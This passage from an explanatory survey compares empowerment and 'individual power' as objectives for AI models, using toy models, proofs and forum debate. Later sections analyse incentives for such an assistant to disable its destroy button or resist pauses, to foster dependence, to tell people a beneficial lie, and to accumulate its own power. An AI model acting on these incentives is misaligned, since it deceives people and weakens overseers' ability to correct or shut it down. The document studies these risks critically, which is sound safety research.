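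Six axioms support this formula. Capability must depend only on how probable each course of events is. It must be 0 exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, and 1 exactly when the goal is fulfilled. Until the goal is fulfilled, capability must depend only on the capabilities in the possible next states and the probabilities of those states, and it must rise continuously as those capabilities rise. The last axiom is an independence condition like those used in rational choice theory. If two situations have the same chance of leading to a particular next state, that state does not affect which situation ranks higher.

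The axioms don't fully determine the formula, because they also allow versions that transform the capabilities before and after averaging, which could penalize risky routes more heavily. Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest version for pragmatic reasons.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues extend the definition to goals that concern a whole course of events, such as eating an apple after finishing the coffee or never entering a certain room. They also allow $\gamma = 1$, which makes capability the probability of success. The examples below use $\gamma = 1$.

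### From many goals to one number

Individual power combines the capabilities into a score in bits:

$$I = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,\zeta}.$$

A person who can reach any of $k$ goals with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits of individual power. Their empowerment would also be $\log_2 k$ bits if those were the only results they could bring about. The two measures can differ, as in the corridor with the pharmacy and the broom cupboard. Suppose the list contains two goals, getting medicine and getting a broom. At first, the person can do either, so their individual power is 1 bit. After somebody walls up the pharmacy and adds three more cupboards, the person can only get a broom, so their individual power falls to $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits, even though their empowerment has doubled.

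Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from seven axioms, which narrow down the possibilities in stages:

1. Every goal counts equally, and more capability means more power. Goals that are equally attainable in two situations don't affect which situation ranks higher, and adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. These requirements force the score to be some function of a sum, $F\bigl(\sum_g f(C_g)\bigr)$.
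2. Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power. This makes $f$ curve upwards.
3. Discounting every capability by the same factor doesn't change which of two situations ranks higher. Only a power function, $f(C) = C^{\zeta}$ with $\zeta > 1$, satisfies this as well.
4. Power over two unrelated matters adds up. Someone who can reach any of two goals in the kitchen and any of four in the garden can reach eight combinations, and 1 bit plus 2 bits should make 3. This requires a logarithm.

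The second stage is a value judgement. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) motivates it by comparing a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. With $\zeta = 2$, the choice between certain outcomes scores 1 bit. The tosses have four possible results, each of which the person can get with probability 0.5, so the sum is $4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$ and the score is 0 bits. Channel capacity is 1 bit in both cases, because the result always reveals which option the person took.

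Most people would agree that the certain outcomes give more power, but the same axiom has less attractive consequences. Someone whose attempts to get medicine and to see a friend each have a 50% chance of success scores −1 bit with $\zeta = 2$. Their score rises to 0 if they can always get the medicine but never see the friend, even if the friend matters more to them.

Treating all goals equally is also debatable, because reaching a hospital then counts for no more than reaching a window seat. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an assistant could weight the goals by a changing estimate of what the person wants, but that would bring back some of the goal inference their method was designed to avoid.

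Heitzig and Potham recommend $\zeta = 2$ on grounds of symmetry. If chance alone decides which of $k$ equally likely goals comes true, the score is $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$. With $\zeta = 2$ this equals $-\log_2 k$, the negative of the score for complete control. The argument works only if the starting state fulfils none of the goals. Elsewhere, they require every state to fulfil at least one goal, so the present state always adds 1 to the sum and the score can't be negative.

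### A fully rational person with every outcome as a goal

Individual power is never lower than empowerment in the special case where the person makes a single choice, each possible outcome is a separate goal, $\zeta$ is 1, and the person always takes the action most likely to achieve their goal.

The proof is short. Let $m_{s'}$ be the highest probability with which any action leads to the outcome $s'$, and let $Z$ be the sum of these values, so that individual power is $\log_2 Z$. Dividing each $m_{s'}$ by $Z$ gives a probability distribution $q$. For any way of choosing actions,

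$$I(A;S') \;\le\; \sum_a p(a)\sum_{s'} p(s'\mid a)\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid a)}{q(s')} \;\le\; \log_2 Z.$$

The first inequality holds because mutual information is the average distance between each action's distribution of results and the mean of those distributions, and measuring from any other distribution can only increase that average distance. The second holds because $p(s'\mid a)$ is at most $m_{s'}$, which equals $Z\,q(s')$. With the switch that fails one time in ten, the person succeeds 90% of the time whether they want the lamp on or off, so individual power is $\log_2 1.8$, or 0.85 bits, while empowerment is 0.53 bits.

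For larger values of $\zeta$, individual power is an upper bound on a version of capacity with an extra penalty for noise. With $\zeta = 2$, this version is the maximum of $I(A;S') - H(S'\mid A)$. For the two coin tosses, it is $1 - 1 = 0$ bits, the same as individual power.

The result would make empowerment a cautious estimate of power if its conditions held in practice, but people make mistakes and most outcomes are not goals. If someone in the four-door corridor ends up at the wrong door three times in ten, their individual power with $\zeta = 1$ is $\log_2 2.8$, or 1.49 bits, while their empowerment is still 2 bits. The difference between walking and running into a room also adds to capacity, whether or not it matters to anyone's goals.

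### How individual power limits the other measures

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found a connection that doesn't require every outcome to be a goal or the person to be rational. It involves goal revelation, the mutual information between the goal a person pursues, $G$, and the resulting course of events, $\xi$. This is the average number of bits an observer learns about the goal by watching what happens, if they start with no idea which of $N$ goals the person has. If a customer is equally likely to want tea or coffee and always gets what they want, anyone who sees which drink they get learns 1 bit. Goal revelation is zero if the person would behave the same way whatever they wanted.

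The quantities form a chain:

$$B \;\le\; I(G;\xi) \;\le\; I(A\to\xi) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}.$$

$B$ is a minimum implied by individual power. $I(A\to\xi)$ is the directed information from the person's actual behaviour, and $\mathfrak{E}$ is closed-loop empowerment, with the whole course of events counted as the outcome.

The first inequality comes from imagining an observer who guesses that the person wanted whatever they got. If no course of events fulfils two goals, the observer never has to choose between them. The guess is right whenever the person succeeds, which happens with an average probability of at least $2^{I}/N$. The guess is therefore wrong with a probability of at most $P = 1 - 2^{I}/N$. To tell the observer the true goal, someone would have to say whether the guess was right and, if it wasn't, which of the other $N-1$ goals was the true one. Fano's inequality, a standard result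 in information theory, uses this idea to limit the remaining uncertainty. Subtracting that limit from the original $\log_2 N$ bits gives

$$B = \log_2 N - h(P) - P\log_2(N-1),$$

where $h(P)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $P$. If $P$ is higher than the error rate of random guessing, $B$ is zero. With four goals that each succeed 80% of the time, $B$ is 0.96 bits if $\zeta = 1$. It is only 0.49 if $\zeta = 2$, because a larger exponent makes the score a looser guide to the success rate.

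The second inequality holds because a person's goal can affect the world only through what they do. Directed information covers everything that their actions carry into the course of events, and it splits into two parts:

$$I(A\to\xi) = I(G;\xi) + I(A\to\xi\mid G).$$

The second part comes from variation in behaviour that the goal doesn't explain, such as trying things at random, and it can't be negative. The usual proof would not work with ordinary mutual information, because it assumes that the goal and events are unrelated once the actions are known. That assumption can fail when people react to events. Suppose someone hopes for either rain or sun, and nods if they get it. Their hope has no effect on the weather, but anyone who saw the nod could work out the hope from the weather.

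The third inequality holds for the same reason that effective empowerment can't exceed capacity.

For the faulty switch, all four quantities are 0.53 bits. There are two goals, each press is the best one for its goal, and the lamp shows which goal the person probably had. In richer settings, empowerment can far exceed the other three. Someone who pursues one of $N$ goals without any randomness uses at most $\log_2 N$ bits of the channel, however large its capacity. They use less if several goals call for the same behaviour. For example, if a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, they use at most 1 bit.

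Because the guarantee starts from individual power, high empowerment doesn't show that a person can reach their goals, but low empowerment does show that their ability to do so is limited. For a person to reach any of four separate goals with certainty, empowerment must be at least 2 bits. If it falls to 1 bit, the formula for $B$ implies that they can succeed no more than about 81% of the time, averaged over the four goals. Measuring capacity can therefore reveal some serious losses of power, although it will miss others.

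### The toggle board

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use an example to show how poorly channel capacity can measure a person's power to reach goals. A person stands in a hub with four rooms around it, and each of their four possible goals is to enter a particular room. There is also a board with seven switches that affect nothing else. At each of three steps, the person can try a door, flip a switch or wait. The robot can either activate the board and lock the rooms, or unlock the rooms and freeze the board.

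If the board is active, the person can flip one of the seven switches or change nothing, which gives eight distinguishable options at each step. Trying a locked door has the same effect as waiting. Over three steps, this gives $8^3 = 512$ courses of events, or 9 bits. If the rooms are open, the person can either wait throughout or enter one of four rooms at one of the three steps, after which they stay there. That gives $4 \times 3 + 1 = 13$ courses of events, or 3.70 bits.

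| What the robot does | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Success rate for each goal | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activates the board, locks the rooms | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% | −∞ |
| Opens the rooms, freezes the board | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% | 2 bits |

A robot that maximized empowerment would lock the rooms, even if only the final state counted, as in the founding definition. The person can leave the board in any of 64 positions, which is 6 bits, while the open rooms give five final locations, or 2.32 bits. Adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit. If the person used the board to signal which room they wanted, goal revelation could rise to 2 bits, but the rooms would still be locked.

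The example assumes that nobody wants a switch in a particular position. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that human goals are few and coarse compared with the states of the world. People care whether a room is clean, for instance, but not where each speck of dust is.

The example is also a weaker objection to the assistants trained so far than it may appear, because most of them, like the one in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, raise effective empowerment instead of capacity. If the rooms are locked and the person keeps trying the doors, nothing they do has any effect and their effective empowerment is zero, so the robot would do better to open the rooms. But if the person gives up and starts playing with the switches, their effective empowerment could rise as high as 9 bits, and a robot trained on that behaviour would have a reason to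 keep the rooms locked.

### The swapped interface

Measuring goal revelation directly would avoid the problem of the toggle board, but it has a different flaw. Suppose a drinks machine has one button for tea and one for coffee, and it delivers the right drink 90% of the time and otherwise nothing. If customers are equally likely to want either, goal revelation is 0.9 bits, because any drink delivered identifies the customer's goal. Now suppose someone swaps the connections, so that the tea button produces coffee and vice versa, but customers keep pressing the button for the drink they want.

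Goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can infer from a cup of coffee that the customer wanted tea. The success rate has fallen from 90% to 0 for both goals, and $B$ has fallen from 0.53 bits to 0. Empowerment and effective empowerment are 0.9 bits before and after the swap, so measuring them wouldn't reveal the problem. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that no formula based on goal revelation alone can guarantee that people get what they want, because mutual information doesn't change when somebody rearranges which outcome goes with which goal.

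A customer who noticed the swap could press the other button, and their success rate would return to 90%. Whether the swap reduces their power therefore depends on what they know and can learn. It would be harder to get around an assistant that understood every request, however phrased, and did something else. A person may also have no chance to learn if the choice comes only once, as with a medical decision.

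Designers of computer interfaces have met the same problem. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) point out in *First Contact* that randomly rearranging the keys of a keyboard makes it much harder to use but doesn't change the mutual information between what a user presses and what happens next, because each key still produces one character. They therefore add a second term to the measure, the mutual information between the current state and the user's command. This term is high when the user's commands are varied overall but predictable in each situation. They assume that people act more randomly when an interface confuses them, which would lower it.

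The researchers tested the combined score on 540,000 examples of people typing, controlling simulated robots and playing games. The average rank correlation between the score and success at the task was 0.43, and in each area people did best with the interface that scored highest. In a separate study, 12 people used a mouse with distorted movements. Within 30 minutes, a program that maximized the score learned a correction that let them reach targets faster than they could with a random interface.

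These results suggest that confusion often shows up as noise. The method would still miss the swapped drinks machine, where customers always press the wrong button. Individual power captures that failure without any assumption about noise, but only because the researcher has specified what the customers want and which button they would press.

### How often the measures disagree

The toggle board and the swapped interface are extreme by design, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each. In every state, the person chose one of eight actions, and each action had five possible outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome was a possible goal, and the person always took the best action for their goal.

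The chain of inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as it must. Empowerment averaged 0.59 bits, goal revelation 0.50 and the minimum $B$ 0.27. Most of the remaining uncertainty about the goal came from noisy outcomes, and only a small part came from two goals sharing a best action, which happened in a third of the states.

Empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8% of the environments. Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time, though Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the result as close to a coin flip. When the two measures were highest in different states, the difference was usually small. On average, the state with the highest goal revelation had more empowerment than about 98% of the states in its environment. $B$ and goal revelation were highest in the same state less often, in 41.8% of environments.

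$B$ always ranks these states in the same order as individual power, so the most relevant comparison is between empowerment and $B$. Their average rank correlation was 0.58, so they put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order. In such an environment, an assistant that maximized empowerment would often increase individual power too.

But the simulation favours agreement, since every outcome is a goal and no connections are swapped. Agreement between empowerment and goal revelation also declined as the number of actions and outcomes grew, from a rank correlation of 0.86 with four actions and three outcomes to 0.70 with twelve actions and eight outcomes. The measures therefore differ somewhat even under conditions that favour agreement. How much they differ in real settings depends on how many of the things people can change are things they might want to change, and a random environment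 can't show this.

### Who writes the list of goals

Empowerment has an advantage that these examples leave out, which is that nobody has to list goals or predict how a person would pursue them. Salge and colleagues ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, and without imagining all the lives they might lead with and without one. A measure of options can assign value to the corkscrew even if nobody has thought of wine, whereas individual power assigns it none unless some goal on the list requires it.

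Empowerment still requires some such choices, because the researcher has to decide what counts as an outcome. If the outcome in the toggle example is only the person's final location, the board gives 0 bits and the open rooms give 2.32, so a robot that maximized empowerment would open the rooms. Leaving the switches out of the outcome has much the same effect as leaving them off a list of goals, but it requires less detail, since the researcher needs to know only that location matters, not which locations people might want.

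Individual power is much more sensitive to how the list of goals is written. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list can distort the score, by mistake or through manipulation, because some goals have many more variations than others and some are much broader. In the pharmacy corridor, if each cupboard counts as a separate goal, walling up the pharmacy and adding three cupboards raises individual power from 1 bit to 2, exactly as it raises empowerment. Goals that are always fulfilled, such as being indoors, can hide a loss. With six of them on the original list, the person's score drops only from 3 bits to 2.81 when the pharmacy disappears. A company that wrote the list for its own assistant would have an incentive to include many versions of whatever the assistant already did well. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximizing individual power could also manipulate the choice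 of goals.

Heitzig and Potham suggest avoiding the need to choose goals by making every possible state a goal. In the simplest version, each state records the history that led to it, so every possible history is a goal. This also makes the score easier to compute. But the original objection returns, because every position of the toggle board is then a goal. With negligible discounting, individual power would be about 9.2 bits with the board active and 4.8 bits with the rooms open, so a robot that maximized individual power would lock the rooms.

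Their 2025 paper had already noted that single-state goals cause problems when someone refines the model of the world. Suppose we add the weather to the model of the four-door corridor, with equal odds of sunny or cloudy. The model now has eight outcomes, and the person can achieve any one of them only half the time. With $\zeta = 2$, their individual power falls from 2 bits to 1, although nothing about the corridor has changed. Empowerment stays at 2 bits because differences that the person can't control don't affect it.

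Economists who study freedom of choice face a similar problem. *Notes on Effective Freedom* compares sets of options by considering a range of preferences a person might have. One set offers more freedom than another if, for each of those preferences, it contains something better than everything in the other set. Depending on which preferences are included, the method can rank sets by how many options they contain or by their best option alone, in which case the options a person doesn't choose have no value.

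The model of the person can also introduce error. In a model where someone can't work out how to use a new door, the door adds little to their individual power, and in one where they never make mistakes, they get the same score as a perfect planner. Heitzig and Potham warn that convenient but inaccurate models could lead to wishful thinking, particularly about human behaviour. When the minimum $B$ comes from a model of the person, it applies to the real person only as far as the model is accurate.

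## How an assistant that maximizes human power would behave

Most of the assistants trained so far raise a person's influence in one narrow task. Cannell (2022) went further in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a forum essay that started a long debate, and argued for making human power the main objective of a highly capable AI. Knowledge, health, money and allies are useful for almost any goal, so an agent with nearly any long-term goal will try to get them first. Researchers call this instrumental convergence and usually cite it as a danger, because an AI with a harmful goal would seek power too. Cannell saw an opportunity in it, because if most human goals require the same means, an AI can supply those means without first learning the goals.

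Cannell considered teaching an AI human values riskier than having it maximize human power. People's values change, so errors in a model of them grow over time, and an AI that locked in a mistaken model could do lasting damage. Power would stay useful whatever people came to want. An AI that sought to increase people's power would also have a reason to give them power over itself. Cannell's main claim was that as an agent discounts the future less and less, the plan that gives it the most power approaches the plan that best serves its real goals. Cannell inferred this from earlier work on instrumental convergence, did not prove it for human goals, and conceded that it fails for some of them.

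Newer experiments support the premise that seeking options leads an agent to useful means. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to reach states from which they could carry out many different skills. The agents learned to gather resources and survive, and in the game Crafter they built a house. But they were increasing their own empowerment, so the experiments don't show what an AI would do to increase someone else's.

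An AI that served others this way would need a precise definition of power. One of Cannell's commenters could not say what it would mean to spend $1 trillion on empowering a pet turtle. Channel capacity is precise, but Cannell noted that it counts billions of dollars in cryptocurrency as already belonging to anyone with an internet connection. Some fairly short sequence of keystrokes would give them control of the money, although they have no feasible way to work out the sequence.

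Individual power avoids this problem because it depends on a model of what the person would manage to do. In a 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham tested it as an objective in one small experiment. A simulated person on a grid was stuck behind a locked door they couldn't open. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal and never learned which one the person wanted. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The experiment shows that the objective can produce useful help, but not that it has an advantage over the older measure, because opening a door also raises capacity. The evidence for a difference comes from proofs about toy models.

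### How many options to offer

An assistant that maximized capacity would offer a person as many options as possible, because every distinguishable option adds to the total. An assistant that maximized individual power would stop at some point, because people choose wrongly more often when they have more to choose from. Heitzig and Potham proved this for a person who picks one of $k$ options, each of which fulfils a different goal. In their model, the person is $e^{\beta}$ times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one, so they pick correctly with probability

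$$C = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. All $k$ goals are equally attainable, so individual power is

$$I = \log_2 k + \zeta\log_2 C.$$

Adding an option raises the first term and lowers the second. The two effects balance when $1/k = \zeta/(e^{\beta}+k-1)$, which gives

$$k = \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}.$$

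With $\beta = 2$ and the recommended $\zeta = 2$, this is 6.4, and the best whole number is 6.

| Options | Chance of picking correctly | Individual power | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 bits | 6.64 bits |

Maximizing effective empowerment wouldn't stop the assistant from offering overlong menus either. If the person is equally likely to have any of the goals, they pick every option equally often, whether or not they pick correctly, so their effective empowerment equals capacity.

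The best menu length depends heavily on the numbers in the formula. It is about 2 options at $\beta = 1$ and 19 at $\beta = 3$, so an assistant that misjudged a person's competence would offer far too few options or far too many. With $\zeta = 1$ there is no best length, because every extra option adds something. The limit therefore depends on the value judgement that reliable control of a few goals is better than unreliable control of many. The model also treats a menu as an unsorted list, but options can be organized, as in a library catalogue that lets people find one book among millions.

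### Confirmation and commitments

People sometimes give an order by mistake. Suppose a person wants an assistant to do either A or B, and names the wrong one 10% of the time. The assistant decides beforehand how many matching orders in a row, $k$, it will require before it acts. If the orders don't match, the person starts again. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$, all $k$ orders are right with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^k$ and all are wrong with probability $\varepsilon^k$. The person has to start again with the remaining probability, $q_k$. Each order takes one step, which the discount $\gamma$ makes slightly costly, so the capability for either goal is

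$$C_k = \frac{\gamma^k(1-\varepsilon)^k}{1-\gamma^k q_k}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, capability is 0.891 for one order, 0.964 for two and 0.958 for three. The assistant should therefore require one confirmation of the original order. (Heitzig and Potham wrote in 2025 that it would ask for confirmation twice, but their later proof shows that it would ask once.) By the same formula, one order is enough at an error rate of 1%, and three are best at 30%. At 50%, one is best again, because a confirmation from someone who answers at random carries no information.

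An assistant that maximized capacity would have no reason to ask for confirmation, because capacity does not account for mistakes. But the proof assumes that each mistake is independent of the last. This assumption fits a slip of the finger better than a misunderstanding, since a person who has misunderstood the question will probably confirm the wrong answer.

Heitzig and Potham also proved that an assistant has a reason to make binding commitments. Suppose it has two unlabelled buttons and plans to bring tea when one is pressed and coffee when the other is. A person who has to guess gets the right drink half the time, so their individual power is −1 bit when $\zeta = 2$. Reliable labels raise this to 1 bit, while capacity is 1 bit with or without them.

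The general proof assumes that the assistant can commit to any complete policy, and that the person is perfectly rational but unsure what the assistant will do. The assistant does best by committing to the policy it would have followed anyway. The person's old plan then works as well as before, and knowing the policy may let them find a better one. Real commitments can't cover every detail of a complicated policy. For an assistant with only a few buttons, Heitzig and Potham suggest grouping the person's possible goals and giving each group a button for the policy that serves those goals best.

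The assistant's incentive to commit comes partly from a deliberate design choice. In the 2025 version, the assistant assumes that people expect it to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to encourage commitments, not because it is realistic.

### Pausing or destroying the assistant

Safety researchers have long asked whether an AI would let people switch it off. Heitzig and Potham studied this question using an assistant that can enable or disable two buttons, one to pause it and one to destroy it. The person has $y$ bits of individual power with the assistant's help and $x$ bits without it. A working pause button adds 1 bit, because both "paused" and "not paused" are on the list of goals, and a working destroy button adds another. At each step, the assistant expects the person to pause it with probability $p$ and destroy it with probability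 $q$.

They conclude that the assistant will usually disable the destroy button, since destruction would end its help for good. It will leave the pause button on unless $p$, $q$ or the gap $y-x$ is too large. In their numerical example, the person has 100 bits with help and 90 without, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The assistant then accepts pauses if it expects them in fewer than about one step in 11.

That threshold is too generous, because the proof doesn't use the objective as they define it. For one person, with the exponents for inequality aversion set to 1, the objective gives each moment a penalty of $2^{-I}$. Every lost bit doubles the penalty. The proof instead raises the number of bits to a negative power, which makes a loss of 10 bits out of 100 look minor. With the penalty as defined, enabling the pause button is better than disabling both buttons only if

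$$\gamma p\,(2^{\,y-x}-1) < 1.$$

For a gap of 2 bits, the assistant accepts a pause if it expects one in fewer than about one step in three. For the 10-bit gap in the example, the limit is about one step in a thousand. The general pattern still holds, but the assistant's tolerance for pauses roughly halves with each extra bit of help it gives, so people would find it hardest to pause the assistant they relied on most.

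The model also leaves out the main reason for having an off switch. It assumes that the person always has more power while the assistant is running, but people most need the switch when the assistant wrongly believes this. Cannell argued that an AI wouldn't need to accept correction if it had the right objective from the start. The commenter JenniferRM replied that if people have to overpower the AI or negotiate with it to get something they legitimately want, it needs to accept correction after all.

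### When people want to use up their options

Charlie Steiner objected that the AI Cannell described would want people to accumulate power and never spend it. Suppose someone saves for ten years to pay for a wedding. An assistant that maximized their options would agree with them until the wedding day, then object to spending the money because that would reduce their options. Cannell's limit describes why people with different goals all save at first, but they save because they intend to use the money later. Steiner added that the AI might persuade or alter people until they wanted power for its own sake. Cannell answered that a very capable AI could create wealth more easily than it could change people, and that it would have to preserve their identity.

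A large empowerment bonus made Du and colleagues' Lunar Lander copilot hover instead of landing, because a craft in the air can reach more places than a landed one. When a commenter cited this result, Cannell replied that the game was too short, and that if fuel were limited and the pilot had years of work to do after landing, a safe landing would leave the most options. This is a fair answer for the lander, but it works only when giving up options now leads to greater power later.

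If a person's goal is at the end of a tunnel, reaching it may never make up for the empowerment they lose by going there. In the founding experiments, five-step empowerment on the open grid was 5.93 bits. At the closed end of a long, narrow tunnel, an agent can reach only six squares in five steps, so its empowerment is 2.58 bits. An assistant that looked five steps ahead would calculate a loss of more than 3 bits if the person walked to the end, even if everything they wanted was there.

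People sometimes restrict themselves on purpose. Tourists on a submarine give up most of their options for a few hours, and protesters tie themselves to trees. JenniferRM's extreme example was someone who decides to die after 500 good years. Cannell agreed that an AI devoted only to that person's power would oppose this, but thought that a well-aligned AI would also prevent it. Another commenter pointed out that several countries allow euthanasia. JenniferRM's argument also applies to smaller choices, because an AI that objects to zero power would object to any choice that left a person with less than the maximum.

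Replacing capacity with individual power reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the assistant blocked the landing completely, the person would lose the ability to reach that goal, so the assistant has a reason to allow the landing. But a fulfilled goal adds no more to the score than one the person is certain to reach almost immediately, and landing puts other goals out of reach. The assistant therefore still has a reason to delay it.

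Heitzig and Potham mention the same motive as an advantage when they discuss confirmation, because delaying an irreversible act keeps the person in control for longer. Their formula for the number of orders assumes an assistant that cares only about the present. In 2025 they reported that more patient assistants ask for confirmation more often, so an assistant that cared a great deal about the future might become tiresome.

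Cannell's "almost" refers to this difficulty. The essay's discussion concedes that some spending, such as on an expensive meal eaten alone at home, really does trade power for pleasure. Cannell suggests using learned human values for the short term and power for the long term, but somebody has to decide when the long term begins. One commenter noted that the assistant will be short-sighted if the cutoff is too early and will hoard if it is too late.

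### Dependence, false beliefs and the assistant's own power

Heitzig and Potham describe several other likely behaviours as hypotheses, without formal analysis. They expect the assistant to follow social norms, because people can plan better when others behave as expected. They also expect it to withhold things a person could use for self-harm, unless it thinks the person is unlikely to use them that way. Both behaviours depend on the assistant having an accurate model of people.

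Other incentives are more troubling, because the objective doesn't distinguish between power that people have by themselves and power that they have only while the assistant is working. An assistant could raise the score by handling someone's accounts, legal affairs and travel so well that they never learned to manage any of them. If it also disabled its destroy button so that they wouldn't lose this help, it would be preserving a dependence that it had created.

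The assistant might also deceive people. Suppose two neighbours would each build half of a footbridge only if they expected the other to do the same, and each doubts the other will. The assistant could tell both of them that the other had already agreed, and the finished bridge would increase what both could do. The lie raises each neighbour's power, so the objective rewards it. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing differences between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the assistant predicts. That would discourage this lie, but not lies about other subjects.

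The assistant may gain power too. If it does research and shares everything it finds, people may understand only some of the results, while the assistant can use them all. The objective does not penalize the assistant for gaining power. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem if human power also rises. It is a problem if the assistant's estimate of human power is wrong, because people will then have to correct a system that has become more powerful.

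Cannell argues that an AI that wanted to empower people would begin by improving itself, because power is useful for almost any goal. It would therefore look much like a selfish AI at first. Cannell accepts that people may be unable to tell the two apart by their words or actions, and proposes examining an AI's internal workings and testing it in simulated worlds.

### Soft maximization and other remedies

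Heitzig and Potham's main safeguard is soft maximization, which means that the assistant usually chooses actions with high scores but doesn't always take the highest. If $Q(a)$ is the long-term human power, in bits, that it expects after action $a$, it takes that action with a probability proportional to

$$2^{\beta_r Q(a)}.$$

At $\beta_r = 0$ the assistant acts at random, and as $\beta_r$ grows it gets closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action. In the key-and-door experiment, Heitzig and Potham raised $\beta_r$ from 1 to 5 during training. At 5, an action that scores 1 bit below the best is 32 times less likely to be chosen than the best, while one that scores 0.1 bits below is only 1.4 times less likely. The assistant stops short of full maximization because any score will leave out some aspects of power, and full maximization could push those to extremes.

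This protects against small errors more than large ones. With $\beta_r = 5$, if a mistake in the model gave a harmful action a score 10 bits above every other, the assistant would be $2^{50}$ times as likely to take it as the next best. The number of available actions also matters. If a thousand actions each scored 1 bit below the best, the assistant would choose one of them 97% of the time. The proofs about commitments and the two buttons assume full maximization, so they don't directly describe the softer assistant that Heitzig and Potham recommend.

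Heitzig and Potham would reduce dependence on the assistant by making it plan as though it might stop working at any step. Suppose that if it does a task for someone, they have 10 bits while it works and 2 if it fails. If it teaches them to do the task, they have 8 bits while it works and 7 if it fails. With a penalty of $2^{-I}$, teaching is better if the assistant expects not to be working more than about 1.2% of the time. They also suggest having it assume a small chance of becoming corrupted and working to reduce human power. This might give it a reason to leave the destroy button on, but their analysis of the buttons doesn't include this kind of corruption.

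Human power could also serve as a constraint instead of the objective. The assistant would pursue some other task on condition that long-term human power never fell, or never fell below its starting level. Heitzig and Potham warn that this condition may be impossible to meet. A strict version could also stop people from spending their savings or landing the craft, so the constraint would have to allow some loss of power. Someone would also still have to give the assistant a goal, because the constraint only limits what it may do.

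## When helping one person reduces another's influence

An assistant trained to increase one person's influence has no reason to protect anybody else's. Suppose an office has two meeting rooms and two people who might need one this afternoon. If each person has a room reserved, each can use it or leave it empty, which gives them 1 bit of empowerment apiece. An assistant that serves only one of them would do better to reserve both rooms for that person, who could then use either room or neither. Those three possible results give that person 1.58 bits and leave the colleague with none, so the assistant would add 0.58 bits to one person's influence by removing 1 bit from the other's.

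### Why influence is partly rivalrous

When people share their surroundings, they also share the channel that carries the effects of their actions. *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2012) analyses this with the mathematics of several transmitters sending to one receiver. In its example, agents A and B are in a corridor one square wide. Each can step left, right or stay, and they can't occupy the same square. With two empty squares between them, each can reach three positions whatever the other does, so each has $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58, bits of empowerment.

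If A stands immediately to the left of B, A's influence depends on what B does. If B steps right, A can still reach three positions. If B stays, A can only step left or stay, which gives A 1 bit of influence. The pair's capacity falls from 3.17 bits when they are apart to 2.5 bits when they are side by side. It would be 2.58 bits if they could coordinate, for example by both stepping right at once.

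A staircase light with a switch at the top and another at the bottom is a purer case of rivalry. Each flip reverses the light. If the person upstairs flips their switch at random half the time, the person downstairs has no influence over the light, and the same is true the other way round. However they behave, their combined influence can't exceed 1 bit. Capdepuy and colleagues found that in general only one agent at a time can use its full capacity. The exceptions are when each agent controls something separate, such as its own lamp.

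Increasing one agent's influence doesn't always reduce another's. Salge and colleagues describe some shared environments as similar to zero-sum games, where one agent's empowerment can rise only if the other's falls. In others, all the agents can pursue their own empowerment and achieve high levels of it.

The relative strength of two agents can determine whether one dominates the other. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* simulates two motorized pendulums with an elastic cord between their tips, and treats each one's actions as noise in the other's channel. Each pendulum is controlled to maximize its empowerment, meaning its influence over its own angle. If one motor is much stronger, its pendulum tends to swing upright and hold the weaker one down. If the motors are about equal, both pendulums can get upright, though each usually has less empowerment than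 a dominant pendulum would.

In the same study, some agents maximize another agent's empowerment instead of their own. With a partner's help, a pendulum could swing upright even though its motor was too weak to do so alone. In a simulated flock of 100, the researchers picked one leader and had all the others maximize its empowerment. The leader's empowerment rose, but the others gave up their own freedom of direction. They lined up with each other while the leader flew the opposite way. In this case the helpers reduced their own influence, but an assistant can also reduce the influence of another person who never agreed to it.

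### Bystander disempowerment

In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether an assistant that helps one person reduces another's influence. They revised the paper in 2026 as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. In their setting, the assistant serves a user, and a bystander whom it has not been told to help acts in the same place. For example, a hospital robot that works for a nurse also moves among patients and other staff.

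Bystander disempowerment is the fall in the bystander's effective empowerment (their influence under their actual behaviour) compared with what it would be under a reference assistant:

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi).$$

$J_B$ is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over time, with later moments discounted. $\pi$ is the trained assistant's policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference assistant's.

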